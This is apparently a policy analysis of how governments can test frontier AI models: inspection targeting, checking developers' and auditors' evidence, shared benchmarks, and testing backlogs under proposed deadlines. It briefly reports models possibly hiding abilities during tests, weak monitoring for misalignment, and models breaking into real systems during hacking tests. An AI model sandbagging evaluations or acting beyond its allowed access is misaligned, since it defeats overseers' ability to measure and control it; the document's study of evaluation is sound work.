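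Random visits to sites the rule didn't select give an unbiased estimate of how many violators it misses. If an agency makes n such visits and finds no serious violators, it can be 95% confident that they make up less than about 3/n of those sites, or about 1% after 300 visits. The agency has to draw the sample from all the sites it oversees. OSHA's lottery was random but drew only from its lists, so it could not reveal dangerous workplaces outside them.

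The OSHA study gives little support to another argument for random selection, that it keeps companies alert because they can't be sure of escaping a visit. A workplace just above the cut-off for a list was about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than one just below. But among workplaces that OSHA did not inspect, those just above the cut-off had no fewer injuries afterwards, so the threat alone seems to have had no effect. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) also found that inspections had no statistically significant effect on other workplaces nearby.

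OSHA did not tell companies that they were on a list until an inspector arrived, and the cut-offs usually changed from year to year. Few managers could have known how likely an inspection was. This would also have made it hard for companies to adjust their reports to stay just below a cut-off, and the researchers found no sign that they had. A company that could predict the rule might well try to avoid selection, so an agency has some reason to keep its choices unpredictable, although the OSHA study doesn't show how much this helps.

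### How far the lessons apply to AI models

An AI evaluator has far less data than these agencies. If it saw fifteen frontier models a year, it would need more than a thousand years to collect as many entries as the OSHA study, and even that sample left some doubt about whether inspections worked. An evaluator therefore can't use machine learning to develop a targeting rule or a lottery to measure how much its tests reduce harm.

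The OSHA results suggest that an AI evaluator may not lose much by using a simple rule, as long as the rule doesn't depend on one noisy measurement. A new model has no four-year record, but the evaluator can combine the model's scores on many tasks across several kinds of hacking or biology. It can also consider the developer's record, such as whether earlier models had weak safeguards or caused incidents.

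The lack of recorded harm is a more serious difference. OSHA's rules work because past injuries are a good guide to future ones. The model that predicted injuries from records and other data explained about 68% of the variation among uninspected workplaces. Nobody has shown that a cheap screen predicts harm from AI models anywhere near as well, and for biological weapons there are no cases to check it against. The evaluator is mostly looking for hazards that have not yet caused grave harm, the kind that targeting by injury rate misses, so it can't wait for incidents before testing for them.

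In this respect an evaluator is more like the Gujarat regulator, which did much better than random choice despite poor information. That is encouraging for the use of expert judgement in triage. But Gujarat's inspectors returned to the same plants year after year, while AI developers replace or change their models within months. Judgement is probably more reliable for companies whose models the evaluator has tested several times than for new developers.

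The argument against equal quotas applies quite well to AI testing. A government might require a deep test of every frontier model for every risk in order to seem thorough and treat companies alike, but an evaluator with a fixed staff would then spend much of its time on models that closely resemble ones it has already tested. As in Gujarat, the extra tests would also achieve little if they mostly found moderate problems and only extreme ones led to action. A government that wants more from its evaluator may need to decide how to respond to moderate findings before it pays for more tests.

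OSHA's practice of checking suspiciously low figures is even easier to copy. If a model writes excellent software but scores far below similar models on hacking, an evaluator should look more closely, because the testers may have used a broken tool or the model may be hiding its ability. An evaluator could also give a model higher priority when its developer refuses to share test results, as OSHA does with workplaces that don't submit their injury figures. If the model is unreleased, though, an evaluator without legal powers still needs the developer's cooperation to test it.

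Random checks of whole models are much less informative for an AI evaluator than random visits are for OSHA. In the earlier example with 12 models, the evaluator would need about 60 random deep tests to reliably distinguish the good screen from one that was no better than having no screen. At one random test per round, the models and the screen would change many times before the evaluator had an answer.

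But an evaluator with few models still has thousands of test runs. It could read a random sample of the transcripts that its software marked as ordinary failures and count how many were really caused by broken tools or refusals. If it read 300 and found no such errors, the true rate would probably be below 1%. Reading them at half an hour each would take 150 hours and cost about $25,000, much less than most deep tests. The evaluator could also give a few randomly chosen low-scoring runs a much larger token budget to see how often its cheap tests miss an ability. These checks measure errors within the tests, so they can't show whether the evaluator has overlooked an entire kind of danger.

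Choosing some test tasks at random and keeping them secret would also make it harder for developers to train their models for the test. Choosing the models this way would help less, since every leading developer already expects the evaluator to look at its strongest one.

Finally, the agencies and the evaluator have different aims. Johnson and colleagues judged each rule by the total number of injuries it prevented. This makes sense for workplaces, where an accident usually harms only the people nearby and missing one dangerous factory barely changes the total. But a single AI model can have millions of users, and one missed danger could cause more harm than all the others together. A rule that does well on average may therefore be a bad rule for an AI evaluator. The evaluator has reason to test a model in depth, even if it probably isn't dangerous, when the harm would be very large and nobody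 could withdraw the model after release.

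## Relying on tests run by developers, auditors and other governments

An evaluator can save money by checking tests that others have run, because checking a result usually costs less than producing it. AI companies test their own models, private firms test them under contract, and several governments often study the same model. But an evaluator saves nothing if it can't tell a careful test from a careless one, because it then has to either ignore the result or trust it blindly.

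### Which tests a government should keep

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes to work out who should test advanced AI. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms. For aircraft, the government helps to develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government judges only the auditors.

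They derive a three-step rule from these cases. First, a government asks how critical the audit is. It is critical if outsiders could suffer serious harm, if nobody understands the risk well, if the company's claims are expensive to verify, or if the evidence is sensitive. Critical audits need a public body or a government-appointed auditor. Second, for other audits, the government asks who already has the staff, skills and access, or could build them cheaply. Having many routine audits to do favours using private firms. Third, the government picks the type of auditor that fits the answers. A company should choose its own auditor only when the risks are well understood and the test is standard.

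Applied to AI, the rule means that governments run the model tests that concern national security, involve sensitive information, or need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could check how a company manages risk and run black-box tests such as benchmarks, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

The evidence for this division is weaker than the rule implies. Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 to 3 on features such as uncertainty and the cost of verification. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66, aviation 2.43 and accounting 1.43. Advanced AI could fall anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, so the scores can't show whether it is closer to nuclear cybersecurity or to accounting. Stein and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not measure whether any of the nine regimes works. They assumed that a regime is effective if its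 auditors suit the industry.

Still, the division is sensible for biology and hacking, where government has secret information that private auditors lack. It is riskier for benchmarks, because an evaluator may use them to choose which models to test in depth. If a private auditor ran the benchmarks badly, the government would choose the wrong models, so the evaluator should check the auditor's benchmark results often, even though each test is simple.

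Audits of how companies manage risk may also be harder to delegate than Stein and colleagues expected. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and an auditor can't show that a company broke a promise to consider something. California can fine large developers up to $1m for each violation of their own policies, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

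In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a similar worry about loss of control and argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or disprove. Governments probably need to set more specific requirements before private auditors can do much of this work for them.

Even with private help, the public body would need a lot of staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds of people for auditing if AI remains risky and a few firms continue to dominate it. Collecting the evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen people. They reached the larger figure by scaling the staff of other regulators to the size of the American generative AI industry, which was $25bn in 2024.

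| Regime | Public staff | Staff scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |

These are the three regimes that most resemble a high-risk AI industry, and their scaled figures differ by a factor of up to 20. The estimate also rises with AI revenue even if the number of models stays the same. Stein and colleagues call it a first, simplistic estimate. "Hundreds" of staff is a plausible order of magnitude, and it is not far from the 185 implied by the Institute for Progress's budget for a fully equipped American center. But the estimate is too rough to base a budget on.

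### Checking a developer's own evidence

Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so a cheap way to check a model is to read the developer's evidence and look for gaps. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, and METR has reviewed several of them. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, which occurs when a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Among them are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that Anthropic's controls would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment it knows about.

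METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

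Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government relying on the public version might have reached the same view of the overall risk but trusted one of the main safeguards too much. An evaluator should therefore ask for the internal version, even when the public one looks thorough.

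The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove parts of it but removed nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions after the company's feedback. A small government team could probably do several such reviews a year. But a conclusion that depends on limited capabilities may no longer hold once the developer trains a stronger model, so the evaluator would still have to measure capabilities regularly.

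An earlier review shows how an evaluator that reads only a developer's report could reject a conclusion that is probably right. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's February report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

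On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun to get nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, plus company computers and workspace, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, but it can remove confidential evidence.

With extensive internal data, METR disagreed with Anthropic on a more specific point. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This matters to a government because a warning threshold is meant to prompt action before the risk becomes high. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the related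 assessment of how far AI was speeding up its research, but METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An evaluator could insist on at least such a table.

Preparing material for an outside check can also reveal problems that a developer has missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A government evaluator that asked only for the results of the first search would have received an honest but incomplete answer.

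### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Some regulators go further and let a company's own employees do the official checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises Boeing employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, while Boeing pays them. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

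The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots, based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA engineers did not know about the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

The House Transportation Committee found that some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had failed to pass on safety concerns. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure. Boeing's delegated unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45, or one for every 33.

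Delegation does not always fail. American airlines had very few fatal accidents in the decade before the crashes, and throughout that time the FAA delegated a great deal of work because it lacked the staff to do everything itself. In December 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it, and restricted the delegation of work on new safety-critical features.

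The case also weakens the aviation comparison in Stein and colleagues' study, which lists aircraft certification as an example of heavy government involvement. The involvement was heavy on paper, but a regulator with about 1,800 staff and formal authority over every stage can still miss the most dangerous part of a design.

The lesson about late changes is probably the most useful one for AI. A developer might test a model honestly and then change its tools or filters. An evaluator that accepts the developer's tests should require the developer to report every such change, and should decide for itself which changes need a new test. It should also be able to speak to the people who ran the tests without going through managers who want to release the model.

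### Auditors who don't depend on the company

An outside auditor avoids some of the pressure that a company's own staff face, but not if the company picks and pays the auditor. Credit-rating agencies have the same conflict of interest when they take fees from the issuers of the bonds they rate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), from the team that ran the Gujarat inspection study, reports a test of a remedy in the same Indian state.

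Gujarat required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. Researchers randomly put about half of 473 such plants under new rules for two years. Under these rules, the regulator randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat fee high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

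Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the cuts came from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the rules mattered more than the auditors' character.

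This is much stronger evidence than Stein and colleagues' comparison, because the researchers assigned the plants at random and measured the truth themselves. Every plant in the new system got all of the changes, so the study can't show which had the largest effect. An AI evaluator that wants a similar result should probably copy all of them.

| Gujarat's rule | Equivalent for AI auditors |
|---|---|
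| The regulator assigns auditors at random | The evaluator draws an approved auditor for each model |
| A central fund pays a flat fee | The evaluator pays a fixed price for each field tested |
| Engineers repeat 20% of readings | The evaluator reruns part of one audit in five |
| Accuracy raises an auditor's pay | Accurate auditors get more pay and more work |

The repeat tests need some adjustment for AI models, because a model may fail a task that it passed an hour earlier, whereas a factory's emissions have a true value at a given moment. Suppose an auditor reports a success rate of 30% and the evaluator reruns 100 randomly chosen attempts. If the auditor is right and the attempts are independent, the evaluator's result will fall within about nine percentage points of 30% in 95% of cases. A result of 45% would be good evidence of a problem. With 400 attempts, the margin shrinks to about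 4.5 points.

The evaluator also has to use its own tools and a larger token budget in the rerun. An auditor who wants to please a developer can write poor instructions, stop the runs early and truthfully report that the model failed. Repeating the same weak test would give the same low score, and checking the auditor's arithmetic would not reveal the problem.

Such a check can be cheap. At AISI's average price of $10 per attempt, 100 attempts at hacking tasks cost $1,000, and having an analyst spend half an hour on each transcript adds roughly $8,400 at the Institute for Progress's staff rate. If private auditors covered 75 combinations of model and risk a year, checking one in five would cost about $141,000 for 15 checks, less than half the cost of one employee at the American center. This estimate excludes the auditors' fees and the work of getting model access, and biology tests that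 need expert judgement would cost more.

A one-in-five chance of a check deters cheating only if the penalty is large. If a check always caught a dishonest auditor, the penalty would have to be more than five times what the auditor gained by cheating. Losing its approval to work on any model might be enough, but only if the government can do without that auditor. Gujarat had plenty of firms to choose from, but few firms can test a frontier model for weapons risks. An evaluator with only two of them on its list can't assign audits very randomly or credibly threaten to drop one.

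### Paying others to build the tests

An evaluator can run tests that someone else builds. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that makes tests and training data for AI, released DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership it and the American center began in February 2025. DualChem has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject, experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them.

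Scale ran the DualChem questions on about 30 frontier models. They typically got about half right, and the best got about 67%. When a model identified a question as having a possible harmful use, it still answered in most cases. DualChem fills a gap because older benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests. Scores are also well below the maximum, which leaves room to tell strong models apart.

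DualChem can only be a screen, though. One of its aims is to show how much a model could help a novice, but it uses a set of questions and doesn't test novices working with the model. The first benchmark also took 20 months from the announcement of the partnership. Scale says it could build more "over and over again", and the next ones will probably be quicker because the two sides have already agreed how to work together.

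Scale kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train their models on them. The center therefore has to trust Scale, which also works for private customers. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. As an inexpensive precaution, the center could write 60 similar questions that Scale never sees. If one developer's models did much better on Scale's questions than on the center's, and other models did not, Scale's questions might have leaked.

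A test from outside can also be dangerous to run. All four break-ins that Anthropic reported happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. One supplier's mistake can therefore affect every evaluator that buys its tests. AISI had a similar incident in its own testing, so building tests in-house doesn't guarantee safety either. The evaluator should check the network connections itself before switching off a model's safeguards, whoever built the test.

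### Sharing the work between governments

Britain and the United States have tested models together since 2024, when their institutes examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Each institute used its own tasks to test hacking and software skills, which produced two independent measurements but saved little work. They worked together again on Kimi K3 in July 2026.

A wider group first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NIST lists a set of key practices and open questions on measuring advanced AI among the network's output. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, members split the work, with Singapore's institute leading on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain's leading on cybersecurity.

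There is a good case for dividing the work further. If one institute's test catches a dangerous ability 80% of the time, a second test that is equally good and fully independent raises the chance of catching it by 16 points, to 96%. If the second institute instead tested an equally serious risk that nobody had covered, it would raise the chance of catching that risk by 80 points. Specialising also helps small countries, which may be able to hire four excellent biologists but not four experts in every field.

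Suppose three institutes each have 50 person-months a year to cover the same three risks. Suppose also that a set of tests for one risk takes ten person-months to build and one to run on each model. An institute that builds all three sets has 20 person-months left, enough to test six models for every risk. If each institute instead builds one set and shares it, each has 40 left, enough to test 13 models for every risk. Each institute still runs the tests itself, so it doesn't have to trust another government's verdict on any model.

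Sharing tests therefore seems a better starting point than sharing conclusions. Governments already accept each other's conclusions in other fields. Britain's medicines regulator, for example, uses foreign approvals to shorten its own reviews, but medicines regulators have had decades to learn how their partners work. AI evaluators have different access to models and sometimes different aims. The American center studies Chinese models partly to compare the two countries' industries, so another government might not want to use the tests it chose.

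Human trials are an exception, because each one needs new volunteers. Four institutes that each planned a trial with about 150 people could instead run one joint trial with about 600, which could detect an effect half as large.

Secrecy will limit how far institutes can rely on each other's tests. An institute may refuse to share a biology test that reveals what its intelligence agencies know, and a test becomes easier to leak each time another country gets a copy. A partner can also lose access to models, as AISI did when it lost early access to American models for 17 days. A country that had left hacking tests entirely to a partner without access would have had no results and nobody able to produce them. Each institute should therefore keep at least one or two specialists in the fields it leaves to others, who can rerun part of a partner's test and recognise a bad one.

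## How testing backlogs form and what deadlines do to them

Proposals for compulsory AI testing often give the evaluator a deadline. An evaluator working near full capacity will miss many deadlines, even if it has enough staff for an average month, because models arrive at an uneven pace. A testing law therefore has to specify what happens to a model whose test is unfinished at the deadline.

### Why queues grow near full capacity

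Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple model of this. AI models arrive at random moments, the evaluator reviews them one at a time in order of arrival, and the length of a review varies randomly around an average. With capacity and arrivals both counted per quarter:

Average time in the system = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

The answer is in quarters and includes both the wait and the review. The share of reviews that take longer than a deadline of t quarters is exp(−(capacity − arrivals) × t). The table below is for an evaluator that can do ten reviews a quarter, or one every nine days. The 21-day deadline comes from a US Senate bill.

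| Arrivals per quarter | Average time to a result | Share taking over 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 of a quarter (18 days) | 32% |
| 8 | Half a quarter (46 days) | 63% |
| 9 | A full quarter (91 days) | 79% |
| 9.5 | Two quarters (182 days) | 89% |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

When arrivals rise from five models a quarter to nine, the work less than doubles, but the average time from arrival to completed test becomes five times as long. Staff can't test a model that hasn't arrived, so they can't use a quiet fortnight to shorten the next queue. With five arrivals a quarter, the evaluator has half its time free and soon catches up after a busy spell. With nine, it has only a tenth of its time free, and the next busy spell usually comes before it has caught up.

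Small changes in capacity or workload therefore have a large effect on the average time when an evaluator is near full capacity. If nine models arrive each quarter and the evaluator raises its capacity from ten reviews to twelve, the average time falls from 91 days to 30. Sending two of the nine models to a quick screen instead of a full review would have nearly the same effect. Leaving a third of the evaluator's time free keeps the queue short, though a finance ministry might see it as overstaffing. Staff can use that time to build new tests, as long as they can drop the work when a model arrives.

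AI releases also cluster, probably because developers respond to each other. For example, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026. Suppose five models arrive on the same day and no others do that quarter. If the evaluator spends nine days on each, it finishes them on days 9, 18, 27, 36 and 45. Three of the five miss a 21-day deadline, even though the evaluator is idle for the second half of the quarter.

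A real evaluator will still see the sharp rise near full capacity, but the exact numbers will differ because it can run several tests at once and choose their order.

### Three agencies that fell behind

Before 2016, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless the agency found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. Congress changed the rule that year, and companies now have to wait until EPA has made a decision. *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, found that EPA typically met the 90-day limit in less than 10% of the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022. EPA completed 1,163 reviews in that period, according to the National Law Review, and between 53% and 90% of them, presumably depending on the year, took 181 days or more.

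EPA mainly blamed a lack of staff. GAO added that the agency had no long-term plan for recruiting and keeping the staff it needed. The new rule also made the shortage visible. Before 2016, a company could proceed even if EPA had not finished its review, so no queue of waiting chemicals formed.

The queue has lasted for years. In early 2026 the American Chemistry Council, an industry lobby group, counted 446 chemicals under review, 409 of them for more than 90 days and 307 for at least a year. EPA received 192 new notices in fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), so the queue held more than two years' worth of notices. If EPA kept receiving about 192 a year and finished 250, it would need almost seven years to cut the queue to 48, a normal quarter's intake. Hiring only enough people to keep up with new notices would not shrink the backlog.

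EPA has tried to improve its information systems and planning. In August 2024 its new chemicals division drafted a strategy with five goals, but GAO found that the draft did not identify the resources needed to reach each goal.

The US chemical facility security programme recovered from a worse backlog. From 2007, the Department of Homeland Security required sites to report chemicals that terrorists might release or steal. It sorted roughly 3,500 high-risk sites into four tiers and asked them for security plans. By early 2013, about 3,120 plans were waiting, and the department was reviewing 30 to 40 a month. GAO estimated that clearing the backlog would take another seven to nine years.

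Part of the problem was a complicated process in which each plan passed from one reviewer to the next. The department had its specialists review each plan together, updated its guidance and introduced a new case management system. By mid-2015 about 900 plans remained, and in December 2016 the department reported that the backlog was gone.

The tiers let the department deal with the most dangerous sites first, which mattered because sites kept operating while their plans waited. But the ranking depended on risk scores that, GAO found, treated every site as equally vulnerable to attack. In 2014 Congress created a faster route for the two lower tiers, but by 2017 only two of about 2,500 eligible sites had used it, perhaps because most had already submitted ordinary plans when it opened. A faster route probably has to exist before the queue forms, and companies have to find it easier than the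 standard one.

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, fell behind on assessing clinical trial applications in 2023. The law gives it 30 days for a first assessment, but many waited much longer. It had lost European work and income after Brexit, and experienced staff had left. The MHRA moved people from other work, brought in more assessors and cleared the backlog by September.

In October 2023 it opened a lighter route for the lowest-risk trials, with a decision in 14 days instead of 30, and expected about a fifth of applications to qualify. In the queue above, diverting a fifth of the nine arrivals would cut the average time for the rest from 91 days to about 33. The real gain would be smaller, since low-risk applications were probably already quicker to review.

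Since January 2024, the MHRA has also relied on decisions by regulators in the United States, the EU, Japan and four other countries when licensing medicines for sale. This reduces work in the same way, because staff can check a partner's assessment instead of starting a new one. It does not explain how the MHRA cleared its trial backlog, because it applies only to licences.

Three cases are too few to prove much. Still, the two agencies that cleared their backlogs changed how they allocated reviewers' time. EPA's experience suggests that a new legal duty without enough staff can create a queue that lasts a decade.

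### What can happen when time runs out

If a review is unfinished at the deadline, the law can let the company release the product, let it do so under conditions, or make it wait. A slow review burdens different people under each rule.

| Rule | Example | Who bears the cost of a slow review |
|---|---|---|
| May ship | US chemicals before 2016 | The public, if the product is dangerous |
| Must wait | US chemicals since 2016, British clinical trials | The company and the people who would have benefited |
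| Ships with conditions | GPT-5.6 in June 2026 | Both, but usually less |

The GPT-5.6 case did not involve a legal deadline, but it shows what conditions could look like. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release because of security concerns, with access approved customer by customer. EPA also uses conditions when it lets a company make a new chemical under an order that limits people's exposure to it.

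American practice in 2026 does not clearly follow any of the three rules. Executive Order 14409, from June, invites developers to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised a framework for these tests in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A developer whose release is held up this way may not know how long the wait will last or what would end it.

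### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, proposes a compulsory test for the most capable models at CAISI, the American center, before release. The requirement would begin only once the center had enough expertise and capacity. The center could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. The blueprint leaves the time limit for Congress to set. If the center missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model "without penalty".

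The blueprint also asks federal agencies not to use frontier models that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, so the developer of an untested model might still lose government customers, although all other customers could use the model immediately.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest". The queue model supports this objection. If arrivals rise from five to nine a quarter, the share of models that could ship before a 21-day test is finished rises from 32% to 79%, with no change in the law. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

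OpenAI reasonably objects that a rule making developers wait would let a government delay any model indefinitely by understaffing the center, or by telling it to work slowly on a company that officials disliked. Letting developers release a model at the deadline removes that power. An extension with a fixed end would also remove it, and would give the evaluator time to recover from a cluster of submissions.

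### Anthropic's framework

In a proposal published eight days later, Anthropic (2026) says there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous models. It offers a range of options and suggests that policymakers could start with a lighter version. The proposal is often described as giving government the power to block a release, but the text is more tentative.

Under the framework, developers would test their own models and publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator with access to the models would review the latest report and give its own assessment of the risks, a job that a government agency could eventually share or take over. A public agency could act on four kinds of violation:

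- The developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe from a model as deployed.

The agency could then seek fines, ban the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. The agency could not act on its own view of the risk, and one option would also require it to go to court first.

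OpenAI's blueprint lets a developer release a model if the government hasn't finished testing it. By contrast, the rule on time and access in Anthropic's framework makes it a violation to give an evaluator too little time, with no exception for one that is short of staff. A developer that released a model while its evaluator had a long queue would therefore risk breaking the rule. However, the ban applies to "further" models, so the model that caused the problem might already be on sale.

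Tying reviews to a six-monthly report would also help with clustering, because an agency or evaluator could schedule different developers in different months. It can't do that if each release starts a review. But a developer could release a much stronger model just after a review. It would have to publish test results for that model, though the outside review might come months later.

### The Secure AI Act

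Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (the Secure AI Act, S. 5061) in the U.S. Senate on 21 July 2026. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release, so the tests would take place at the NSA. NIST, the American center's parent body, would keep a public register of models and host a board that decides which abilities are dangerous enough to count.

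The bill requires developers to give access to their models, but it does not require testing to be finished before release. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, notes that the bill does not specify what happens if testing takes longer than 21 days. Developers would also not have to follow the NSA's advice. Nothing in the text stops a developer that gave access on time from releasing an untested model on the planned date.

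The penalty clause is confusing about whether a developer would be fined for the NSA's delay. It sets a fine of at least $100,000 for each day a model is available without security guidance that only the NSA can supply. But the fine applies only to those who break the access rule, so a developer probably wouldn't be fined because the agency was late.

The minimum fine is low, even for a developer that refused access. A company with $500m a year in AI revenue, the level at which Anthropic's framework would start to apply, earns about $1.4m a day, so the fine would be about 7% of a day's revenue. The developer would also get seven days after a warning to withdraw the model and hand over access. That makes sense for a closed model, but if the developer had published the weights, people would already have copies.

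### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals is law. The two companies' documents have no legal force, and the Senate referred Warner's bill to its Commerce Committee. King & Spalding thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it.

The FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan House bill, centres on independent audits, transparency and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It was one of many AI bills that summer. By mid-September, 11 had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

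### Why triage decides the outcome when untested models may ship

Suppose one of the five models that arrive on the same day is dangerous. Under a must-wait rule, the evaluator tests all five within 45 days. The order affects how long each developer waits, but not whether its model is tested.

Under a may-ship rule with a 21-day deadline, the evaluator has time to test only two of the five models, so its testing order determines which three go on sale untested. If it picks the order at random, it has a 40% chance of testing the dangerous model in time. If a quick screen ranked that model in the top two 80% of the time, the evaluator's chance would double to 80%, ignoring the day or two the screen would take.

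A may-ship rule also gives developers less reason to care about the evaluator's staffing. Companies complained about EPA's delays because they cost money. An AI company that may release on time regardless loses little if the evaluator is overwhelmed, and could gain by submitting a model in a busy week or by being slow to provide working access. A law can deal with slow access by starting the evaluator's deadline only when its tools run properly on the model, just as EPA's 90 days begin only once the agency has confirmed that a company's notice is complete.

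The evaluator should also finish its most important tests even if the deadline has passed. A late result can still lead a developer to fix or withdraw a closed model, but it is much less useful for an open-weight model. When developers may ship once the deadline passes, the evaluator therefore has good reason to prioritize open-weight models that look dangerous.

Khan and ARI disagree about whether a government could avoid the problem by testing everything. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and thinks a government could assess them itself. ARI expects the number of developers, risks and versions to grow, and thinks the government can keep enough expertise but probably can't run enough tests. The answer depends on how much spare capacity a government will pay for. In the earlier example of 75 model-risk combinations a year, the average time to a result would be 73 days with capacity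 for 80 tests a year and 15 days with capacity for 100.

### What a must-wait rule would cost

Suppose each developer in the same cluster of five submits its model 21 days before the planned release. Under a must-wait rule, three releases slip by 6, 15 and 24 days, a total of 45 days. If each model would bring in $500m a year, the delays postpone about $62m of revenue. That is nearly three-quarters of the $84m a year that the Institute for Progress thinks a fully equipped American center would need. The true loss would be lower, because many customers would keep paying for the developer's older model. Even so, extra capacity could easily cost less than the delays, whoever pays for it.

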